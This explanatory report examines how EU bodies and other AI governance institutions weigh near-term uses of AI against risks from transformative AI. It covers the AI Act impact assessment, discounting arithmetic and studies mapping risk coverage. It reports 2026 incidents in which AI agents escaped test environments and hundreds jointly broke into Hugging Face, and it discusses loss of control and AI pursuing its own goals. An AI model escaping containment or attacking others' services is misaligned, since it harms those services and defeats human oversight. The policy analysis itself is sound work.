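# How AI governance bodies weigh present uses of AI against the risks of transformative AI

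## What is being weighed, and by whom

The European AI Office puts the EU's AI Act into practice. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its staff must help hospitals, firms and public services adopt AI faster, and must also prepare for AI models that might escape human control. The head of the office is responsible for its six units, which, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*, include one for "AI Safety" and one for "AI in Health and Life Science".

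The European Commission set up a network of screening centres that use AI to detect and diagnose cancer and cardiovascular disease. The network is part of the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's 2025 programme to spread the use of AI. Almost 270 healthcare organisations joined between February and April 2026, according to the Commission's *First meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026). At the network's first meeting, in May, members discussed how to choose AI tools, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, says the network aims to reach every member state by the end of 2029.

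The other half of the job became more pressing in August 2026, when the office gained the power to enforce the rules on the most capable models. Providers of these models must address the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists that risk alongside chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. In November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped their test environments and got into other companies' services. In one case, some 700 agents running on OpenAI models worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.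 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The European Commission's AI Office does all this with a small staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in mid-2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The safety unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office's duties are also growing. A ban on AI systems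 that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, and the office shares its enforcement with national authorities (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

### The terms

Near-term deployment means the use of AI systems that exist now or are about to go on sale, along with the resulting benefits and harms. It includes the screening tools and the "nudification" apps.

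Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many products. The Act distinguishes the model from the systems built on it, such as chatbots, so the same model can be part of a hospital's letter-writing tool and an agent that searches for flaws in software. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. That exclusion could matter because the escapes that worried the AI Office happened during tests.

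A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Article 3 of the EU AI Act doesn't define the term, but its nearest equivalent is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Both terms are relative, so a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear. The Act uses high-impact capabilities to define systemic risk, which is a risk specific to models with those capabilities. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

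Transformative AI is the hardest of the terms, and it did not come from lawyers. Holden Karnofsky, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced it to explain what his organisation wanted to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition: AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that wording leaves a great deal of room for judgment, he added a more detailed version that looks mostly at what AI can do. AI would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

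- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- it took the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology that itself became the main driver of such a transition.

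Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (one that far exceeds people in nearly everything). A system that was brilliant at a few branches of science and poor at the rest could still be transformative, and it would not need to think like a person.

Other writers adopted the term but defined it differently. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which would include a surveillance system that shifted political power but did little for economic growth. Michael Horowitz's definition, from the same year, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but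 falls short of superintelligence. By that definition, many products on sale in 2026 already qualify. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe returned to the comparison with the industrial revolution, but required only that the long-term effects "may be" as profound.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone split the term "transformative AI" into three levels, all involving change that nobody could in practice reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. They thought this level might need no technical advance, only wider use of existing surveillance tools or drones. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky had this last level in mind, and it is what "transformative AI" means from here on.

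The looser sense is common in official documents. The European Commission lists among the AI Office's tasks helping the Commission use "transformative AI tools", which plainly does not refer to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser conceded that most people who encountered his organisation's definition misunderstood it. An official who finds the word "transformative" in a strategy paper should ask how large a change it refers to.

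### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People who argue about AI policy tend to sort problems into near-term and long-term ones, and often sort each other the same way. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between their concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that writers used the labels inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. For example, one guide to AI policy work defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. The first definition is based on date and the second on technology, so neither covers a harm that today's software will cause in twenty years.

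Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four questions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: how capable the AI causing the problem is, how soon the effects on society come, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each answer lies on a spectrum. Capability and timing are two things "term" might mean. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose the problems they do, and anyone who looks for the most extreme effects usually has to accept more speculation.

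When people mix up the questions, the two sides of an argument end up addressing different claims. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat because experts did not expect it soon. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and could achieve anything.

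Three familiar worries look different once the questions come apart.

| | How capable must the AI be? | How soon is the effect? | How certain is it? | How severe is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Software already on sale is enough | Immediate for the rejected applicant; decades if it entrenches inequality | Fairly well understood | Serious for one person; large in total if many employers use the same tool |
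| Job losses | Today's systems for some tasks; far more capable ones for most jobs | From now to decades ahead | Size and timing in dispute | From hard years in one occupation to upheaval across the economy |
| Loss of control | Today's agents for brief escapes; probably much more capable ones for a lasting loss | Incidents now; a lasting loss at an unknown date, if ever | Incidents on record; a lasting loss speculative | From damage to another firm's services to catastrophe |

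Prunkl and Whittlestone did not place these cases themselves, and several of the placements are debatable. One is the treatment of hiring software as the clear near-term case. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting, irreversible consequences for inequality. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left bias out of their levels of transformation because, they argued, humanity has made progress against it over the past century and so can reverse it to a significant degree. The question is still open, and assessors who count only this year's rejected applicants are assuming, without saying so, that the harm will not last.

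Job losses are difficult to weigh because the phrase covers everything from a translation agency letting staff go to Karnofsky's case of machines able to do most of the world's paid work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought AI might spread much faster than electricity did because it runs on information technology already in place, which would leave employers less time to find new work for displaced workers.

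In 2020, loss of control would have been near the far end of every column. The incidents of 2026 have moved its milder forms to the near end. They are weaker evidence about the severe form, in which people lose control for good. If an agent leaves a test environment and engineers then shut it down, the incident shows that containment can fail, but not how likely a permanent loss of control is.

### How fast the technology is moving

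The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. The report came out in February, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in the months after. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. Forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, if it does, but some now expect it within the life of a law passed this year. On those forecasts, the effects would be long-term only in the sense that they last a long time.

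### Who can decide what

The bodies that deal with these questions have very different powers, and international panels have the least. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, but it selects the evidence it presents to governments. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. It left such broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a separate United Nations scientific panel. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

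AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, also helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. These institutes can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but they generally cannot order the company to withdraw it. The AI Office is unusual in combining the two roles, since it enforces the law and, according to the OECD, represents the Commission in the international network of such institutes.

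Legislatures make and change the rules, and in the EU the Parliament does this together with the Council. On 6 May 2026, members of a parliamentary committee said that EU rules could not cope with the cybersecurity risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos and called for urgent action, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The next day, negotiators agreed a package to simplify the AI Act, which postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, until December 2027 and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). As a result, the EU has been able to enforce its rules on loss of control, supposedly the long-term worry, since August 2026, more than a year before its rules on biased hiring are due to apply.

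Regional blocs differ mainly in whether their decisions are binding. EU regulations apply directly in every member state. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have issued AI strategies and guides, which their members need not follow.

Executive agencies apply the law to particular companies. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose penalties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of the Act, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and Virkkunen has said that investigations may follow. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor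 covers those that EU institutions use.

The AI Office has no legal existence apart from the Commission, and the Act's references to the office are legally references to the Commission. The Commission also drafts the EU's laws, which gives the office's officials a further role. Before the Commission proposes a major law, its staff normally write an impact assessment, the official study of a problem, the policy options and their costs and benefits.

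## Drafting an official assessment, and why it stays with the present

The European Commission published its *Impact Assessment* of the planned AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with the draft law. The assessment follows the usual order for such a study. Staff receive a mandate, define the problem, describe what would happen without a new law, compare options, estimate costs and benefits, report what the public told them and send a draft to a scrutiny board. The drafters left out nearly all consideration of more advanced AI through a series of individually reasonable choices, although none of these steps required them to do so.

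### The mandate and the problem

Section 1.5 sets out the scope in about half a page. The drafters were to examine the case for an EU framework on the development and use of AI systems. They left out AI for purely military purposes, which falls under foreign and security policy, and left liability and the revision of product-safety laws to separate initiatives. The section sets no time limit and doesn't exclude any level of capability.

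Political leaders had already narrowed the request, though. In 2017 the European Council, where heads of government meet, called for "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. By October 2020 it wanted a clear decision on which AI applications should count as high-risk. The European Parliament assigned AI's future impact on the economy to a special committee of its own. So the drafters started with a question about applications.

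They then defined six problems, over about fifteen pages: risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, authorities' lack of power to enforce existing law, legal uncertainty for firms, public mistrust, and national rules that might split the single market. Much of the evidence on rights comes from individual cases. A Dutch court found that SyRI, a system for spotting welfare fraud, interfered unduly with people's private lives. A Finnish tribunal stopped a lender from using certain statistical methods to score applicants. In Britain, a speech-recognition system used to catch cheats in English exams reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people.

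The drafters also described the technology as it stood. In a footnote they wrote that most AI systems were, "for now", rule-based, meaning that they follow instructions written by a programmer rather than learn patterns from data. They gave no source, and the main text said only that systems in use often combine the two techniques. The footnote may well have been right about installed software, but it was a poor guide to where the field was going. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model that could write passable prose on most subjects.

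The drafters had some of what they needed to take a longer view. They traced the problems to five characteristics of AI, including unpredictability and autonomous behaviour. They also gave the example of an industrial robot, told to maximise the work rate in a workshop, that hurts someone in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Researchers who worry about loss of control often start with the same fault, an objective that leaves out something important, and ask what happens when the system is far more capable, which the drafters did not do.

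Section 2.3, on how the problem will evolve, is less than a page long. The European Commission expected firms to publish more unenforceable ethics codes, and thought that untrustworthy products might turn the public against AI as a whole. Better techniques for transparency and fairness might help, but unevenly. As AI spread into more sectors, the problems already described would affect "an ever-growing share of citizens' life". In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, this forecast looks further ahead in time but assumes the same level of AI capability.

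### The baseline and the options

The baseline, in section 5.1, describes the EU without an AI law. Reviews of the rules on machinery and consumer products would continue, the Digital Services Act would cover online platforms, and industry would write voluntary codes. Violations of rights and risks to safety "may grow". The main figure is a forecast that the EU market for AI would be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025.

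The drafters' only doubt about that forecast was that it might be too high, because the public might turn against the technology. In March 2020 one firm had predicted that the market for facial recognition would grow by 14.5% a year until 2027. By June, IBM had stopped selling the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The baseline does not include a case in which AI becomes much more capable than anyone had planned for.

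This omission matters more than the short section on the future, because officials measure every option against the baseline. If AI in the baseline never becomes more capable, a measure whose benefits depend on more capable AI will show no benefits. For example, an official could propose a reporting duty for developers of very advanced models and find only costs.

The drafters compared five options:

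- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
- separate laws for particular sectors or uses;
- one law with binding duties for high-risk applications;
- the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, which the Commission called option 3+ and preferred;
- one law with binding duties for all AI.

These options differ in legal force and in how many applications they cover. Section 5.7 lists alternatives within the options that the drafters considered and dropped. They include a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places, bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control, a requirement on environmental and societal well-being, and an additional assessment of effects on fundamental rights. None would have made a developer's duties depend on how capable its system was.

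The European Commission chose a broad definition of AI so that the law would not become outdated, and planned to add new uses to the high-risk list by amendment as evidence came in. But the list would still cover only particular uses, and under the preferred option a firm would have each high-risk system certified for a specific intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so the duties would have fallen mainly on whoever turned it into, say, a recruitment tool.

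There was a respectable argument for working this way. The Commission had hired two consulting firms and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to survey the risks. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI depend heavily "on the context and the specific use". That describes biased hiring software well, because it does harm only when an employer uses it on applicants. It fits less well when a model can help with a cyberattack whichever product it is part of.

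### What the drafters counted

Chapter 6 covers both costs and benefits but estimates the costs far more precisely. The drafters used the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time a new duty takes by an hourly wage. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. New duties on data, documentation and information for users would cost at most €10,780. Firms would do about a third of that work anyway, so the drafters put the extra cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. They called this roughly 4–5% of the development cost, although €7,000 is only 4.1% of €170,000.

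They then estimated the cost for the whole EU, where investment in AI might reach €65 billion in 2025. Between 4% and 5% of that is about €3 billion, but they expected only 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk, so they put the total at between €100 million and €500 million. Checks by outside bodies would add about €100 million.

| What the drafters estimated | Their figure | Latest year |
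|---|---|---|
| Gain in world output from AI | About 16% in total, or 1.2% a year | 2030 |
| EU market for AI | €32–66 billion | 2025 |
| Cost of complying, high-risk systems | €100–500 million | 2025 |
| Cost of outside checks | About €100 million | 2025 |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | "Not quantifiable" | None |

The top row comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, and the drafters used it in the introduction as a reason to want more AI. A footnote compares it with steam engines, which raised labour productivity by 0.3% a year in the 1800s, and information technology, which raised it by 0.6% a year in the 2000s. Growth in output and growth in productivity are different measures, but the comparison implies that AI could have a larger economic effect than steam, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. The drafters did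 not return to this idea when they discussed social impacts. They gave employment one paragraph, writing that AI would destroy some jobs, create others and change many more, with an uncertain net effect.

The staffing estimates are also out of date. The drafters estimated that national authorities would need between one and 25 full-time posts in each member state, and that a European coordinating board would need ten. The AI Office, which does much more than coordinate, now has more than 140 staff.

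### Consultation and scrutiny

The Commission had consulted the public in 2020 on its White Paper, which set out its plans for AI, and received more than 1,200 contributions. Citizens made up 35% of respondents and small firms 7%. Renda and colleagues analysed 6,667 written answers and 408 position papers, and grouped the arguments under the definition of AI, the costs of regulation, the choice of supervisors and the requirements for high-risk systems.

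People disagreed considerably within those headings. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities wanted binding duties only for high-risk applications, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object to that limit. More than half of the citizens who answered wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces. These disagreements were about how strictly to regulate uses that people already knew about. The consultants did include a longer-term concern in their list of rights that AI might affect, which was protection against lasting damage to the living standards of future generations. It appears at the end of the list, next to consumer protection and freedom of assembly.

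The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer of impact assessments, made the last check and rejected the first draft. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Board found in December 2020 that the draft did not explain how the law would fit with the planned liability rules, what the options contained, or how heavily the costs would fall on small firms. In March 2021 it approved a revised version but still objected that the drafters had not justified their cost figures or given their sources.

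The Board did not object to the time horizon in either opinion. It did ask how officials could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, keep adapting and behave unpredictably. That question could have prompted a discussion of future systems, but the Board's other requests discouraged one. It wanted firmer support for the list of high-risk systems and asked how a list that kept changing could give firms legal certainty. A drafter who had to satisfy the Board would have been unwise to add a section on systems that did not exist.

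### How general-purpose models got into the law

The proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments and the Parliament added such rules over the next two and a half years. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, suggested an article on "general purpose AI systems" that would mainly have kept them outside the law unless somebody put them to a regulated use. France took the chair in 2022 and instead proposed duties for the firms that supply them.

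OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later the Council adopted its negotiating position. Under it, some of the duties for high-risk systems would extend to general-purpose ones, but the Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment of how to apply them. In June 2023 the Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models", the term it preferred, into its own text. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. In December the negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

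The further impact assessment that the Council had asked for was dropped, and the Commission did not redo its own. This was probably lawful, because the Court of Justice held in a 2019 case, brought by the Czech Republic over firearms rules, that EU lawmakers may sometimes skip an impact assessment if they have enough information from elsewhere. But it means the EU wrote its rules for the most powerful models without a study comparable to the one it had for recruitment software, where it estimated the cost of its rules to the nearest euro.

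### Why the work stays with the present

People offer several explanations for this pattern, and the documents support some of them better than others.

The European Commission's main legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows common rules when they improve the single market. A drafter therefore has to show that differences between national laws obstruct trade in goods and services, or soon will. This is easy to show with existing products. The method of enforcement came from product safety, where a manufacturer proves that a known product is fit for a known purpose. Still, Article 114 must have left room for a longer view, since the rules for general-purpose models now rest on it too.

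The demand for numbers is equally well documented, but it explains less of the assessment's focus on the present than it seems to. The Board pressed the drafters about costs in both of its opinions. Yet in the table of benefits attached to the second opinion, the European Commission marked the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". The assessment spent fifteen pages on present harms even though they had not been quantified either.

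The rules of evidence are a stronger explanation for the assessment's focus on the present than quantification is, because present harms had cases that the drafters could cite. They could point to a judgment or a regulator's decision for many of their claims about rights, and the Board wanted more support of this kind. How much this discouraged anyone from writing about future systems can only be inferred, since no document shows a drafter cutting such a passage.

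The influence of consultation on the assessment is only partly documented. The records show who responded and what they argued about. People who will live with the AI of 2045 could hardly have responded in 2020, but the records cannot show that different respondents would have changed the result.

The influence of electoral terms is only an inference, drawn from the fact that the Commission's mandate ran from 2019 to 2024 and the cost figures in its assessment stop in 2025. The figures may stop there because they depend on forecasts from market-research firms, and the series the consultants used ended that year. The drafters may also not have seen the change coming, as many specialists did not.

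### What a cut-off does to a distant loss

Economists discount future costs and benefits, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A simple calculation shows that discounting is not the main cause of the focus on the present here, though people often blame it for short-sighted policy.

Suppose that AI might cause a loss of €100 billion in 24 years. (The numbers are made up for illustration.) At a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss is worth 100 ÷ 1.03²⁴, or about €49 billion today. If the chance of it happening is 10%, the expected loss is about €4.9 billion. But if the assessment covers only the next ten years, the expected loss it counts is zero.

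The Commission recommends the 3% rate to its staff in the 2023 edition of its Better Regulation toolbox, the manual for impact assessments. The 2017 edition, which applied when staff assessed the AI Act, recommended 4%. At 4%, the expected loss would be €3.9 billion, which is smaller but still substantial. At 3%, even a loss a hundred years away keeps about 5% of its value.

Discounting removes about half of the €100 billion in this example. The 10% probability then removes nine-tenths of what is left, so anyone who disputes the result should argue mostly about that probability. The cut-off removes the entire amount, and would do so even if the loss were certain.

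The difference is large enough to change a decision. A policy that lowered the probability from 10% to 9% would be worth about €490 million today, close to the top of the Commission's estimate of the total cost of complying with the high-risk rules. With a ten-year cut-off, the same policy would be valued at zero.

The 2021 drafters adopted no rule setting a cut-off, but the calculations in Chapter 6 end in 2025, four years after publication. The chapter has no discount rate because there was nothing to discount. An official who wants to know whether an assessment gives the long term serious weight should check the last year it covers before checking its discount rate.

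### The case for staying with the present, and its limits

The best defence of limiting an official assessment to present uses is that AI has already harmed people. Somebody wrongly refused a loan or deported because of a faulty voice test has a claim on the government now. Officials know what went wrong and can often say what would have prevented it. Requiring tests for bias will help some actual applicants, but rules written for the AI of 2045 may address a machine that nobody builds.

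An assessment of present uses is also easier to check. Outsiders can read the judgments that the drafters cited and redo their arithmetic, such as the division of €7,000 by €170,000. If a minister bans a product because of a forecast for 2045, nobody will be able to prove the forecast wrong until long after the minister has left office. In the market figures, two research firms differed by a factor of two on the size of the same industry only four years ahead, which suggests how inaccurate a forecast for 2045 might be.

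Lobbyists can also use forecasts to mislead officials, who are harder to fool if they consider only harms that have already happened. A developer can promise enormous growth to get lighter rules, or warn of enormous danger to get rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. The European Commission recognised part of this problem when it warned that AI producers might exploit what they know to misrepresent risks.

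The drafters applied that protection unevenly in 2021. They accepted McKinsey's forecast for 2030 as a reason to promote AI, and cited another by the same institute of what fast adopters would gain by that year, but they considered no forecast of danger over a similar period. If speculation is unsafe, that applies to forecasts of benefit as well as harm, and consultants who advise companies on AI have an interest in what those forecasts show. To be consistent, the drafters would have had to remove the growth figures or include some equally uncertain estimates of harm.

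Waiting for cases works when a society can repair the harm and learn from it. Compensation can help a rejected applicant, and a court can stop the use of a system like SyRI. The drafters imagined consumers moving to more trustworthy companies "after a sufficient number of incidents", and added that damage would be done in the meantime. That damage is tolerable when the product is a bad chatbot. Waiting fails for a harm that is both very large and permanent, because the first full case comes too late for society to act on what it learns.

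The horizon was too short even for the applications the drafters had in mind. According to the European Commission, they planned a full review five years after the law began to apply. The Act's general starting date was August 2026, so the review would have come in 2031, ten years after the assessment. Their estimates of compliance costs were for 2025. The duties on recruitment software have now been delayed until December 2027, so employers and their suppliers will start paying those costs about two years after the last year covered by any estimate.

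## Checking an assessment for missing risks

Reviewers can spot a weak paragraph in a draft assessment more easily than a missing subject. The 2021 assessment started from six problems its drafters had chosen, and a reviewer who reads only that text will tend to think about the same six. One remedy is to take a list of risks that somebody else drew up and mark how fully the document treats each one. Researchers have done this for about a thousand documents, and their results suggest which subjects officials tend to leave out.

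### A map of a thousand documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tried out a method for checking more than 950 laws, standards and other official texts against one list of AI risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University where some of the researchers worked, supplied the documents from AGORA, its archive of texts that deal directly with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where others worked, supplied the list, which sorts most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds.

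Reading that many documents by hand would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a language model. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then gave every document a score for each of the 24 risks:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures;
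- 3 if it sets out measures against the risk explicitly, usually in a paragraph or more.

To score 2 or 3, a document has to address the risk itself. A law that sets up an AI regulator does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the researchers had extended the map to more than 1,000 documents by April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most widely covered risks were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy, and decisions that nobody can explain.

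The five least covered risks were more varied. The welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient received the least coverage, followed by multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI agents interact and may collude or trigger failures in one another. The other three were the devaluing of human work and creativity, the concentration of power in the owners of the most capable systems, and environmental harm from data centres and hardware.

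### Breadth and depth

Counting the documents that mention a risk reveals little about how seriously they treat it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured mentions and seriousness separately, using the scores for 684 American federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

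Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk (a score of 2 or 3). Depth is the share scoring 3 among the documents that mention the risk.

Security flaws in AI systems have the greatest breadth of any risk. In the study's appendix, 259 documents score 2 and 73 score 3, so 332 mention the risk. Breadth is 332 ÷ 684, or 48.5%, and depth is 73 ÷ 332, or 22.0%. For the concentration of power, 20 documents score 2 and one scores 3. Breadth is 21 ÷ 684, or 3.1%, and depth is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

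Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all documents that treat a risk in detail. This comes to only 10.7% for security flaws, the most widely mentioned risk, and 0.15% for the concentration of power. Hung and colleagues warn that the depth figures for rarely mentioned risks are fragile. If one more document had discussed the concentration of power in detail, its depth would have nearly doubled, to 9.1%.

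Counting only how many documents mention a risk can hide large differences in how thoroughly they address it. Toxic content, AI that pursues its own goals against those of people, and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents. But 17 of the documents on toxic content set out detailed measures, compared with 10 for AI that pursues its own goals and two for environmental harm.

### What the experts feared

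To check whether officials were writing about the right risks, Hung and colleagues used a survey from the same MIT group. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

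For each risk they knew about, the experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the average was still above 10% for five of them.

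Hung and colleagues used a different set of survey answers, on how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. They converted the experts' ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector. A sector with the top rating that appears in 30% of those documents has a gap of 0.70. Finance had the largest overall gap. Experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks mention it. The gaps are nearly always positive because documents aren't expected to discuss every sector, so they are useful mainly as a ranking.

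For an official checking for missing risks, the severity estimates are more useful than the sector ratings, although neither study compares them with coverage. Six risks can be set side by side:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 36.7% | 16.3% | 7% |
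| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 32.5% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% | 9% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 19.4% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 11% |

Federal documents rarely mention three of the five risks that stayed above 10%. One of the other two, weapons and cyberattacks, is missing from the table because the study's appendix swaps its definition with that of fraud, so it is unclear which of the two risks each count refers to.

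The percentages in the last column are much less reliable than the counts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and that a loss of $100 billion may not be comparable to a million deaths or a permanent dictatorship. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, the death of some 800 million people. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so a different panel rated each row, with as few as 34 people rating environmental harm.

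One question avoided this last problem because all the experts could choose from the full list. When they picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%). The concentration of power is therefore the strongest candidate for a real omission, because experts rank it high on both questions and only one of 684 documents deals with it in detail.

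The survey does not help in this way with AI welfare, which none of the 684 documents mentions. Its harm scale did not cover harm to an AI system, and several experts said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their charts and warned against taking the low scores to mean that the subject is unimportant.

### Where loss of control falls

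Federal documents mention some future risks more often than some present harms. Dangerous capabilities, which include deception, weapons design and the ability of a system to spread itself, appear in 123 documents. Unfair discrimination, the standard example of a present harm, appears in 87. Detailed measures appear in 40 documents for dangerous capabilities and 37 for discrimination. Inequality and declining job quality appear in only 36 documents, although some of these effects have already begun.

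The list has no separate entry for loss of control. The closest entry, AI that pursues its own goals, has 38 mentions. Other parts of the subject fall under dangerous capabilities and "loss of human agency", which covers people handing over key decisions to machines and appears in 64 documents. An official who looked only at the closest entry would underestimate how much Washington has written about the problem.

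Hung and colleagues offer a better explanation than timing. Risks that resemble something regulators already handle, such as a data breach or a security flaw, get more attention and detail. Officials can name a firm that must fix the flaw and a standard it must meet. Officials write less about harms that build up gradually, have many causes or raise disputes about who should gain and who should lose. Competition between developers or states fits this account differently, since 251 documents mention it but only 41 propose anything detailed.

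Multi-agent risks are the clearest example of the danger of leaving out a subject because it is unfamiliar. Only nine of the 684 documents studied mention them. AI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face about six months after the study period ended.

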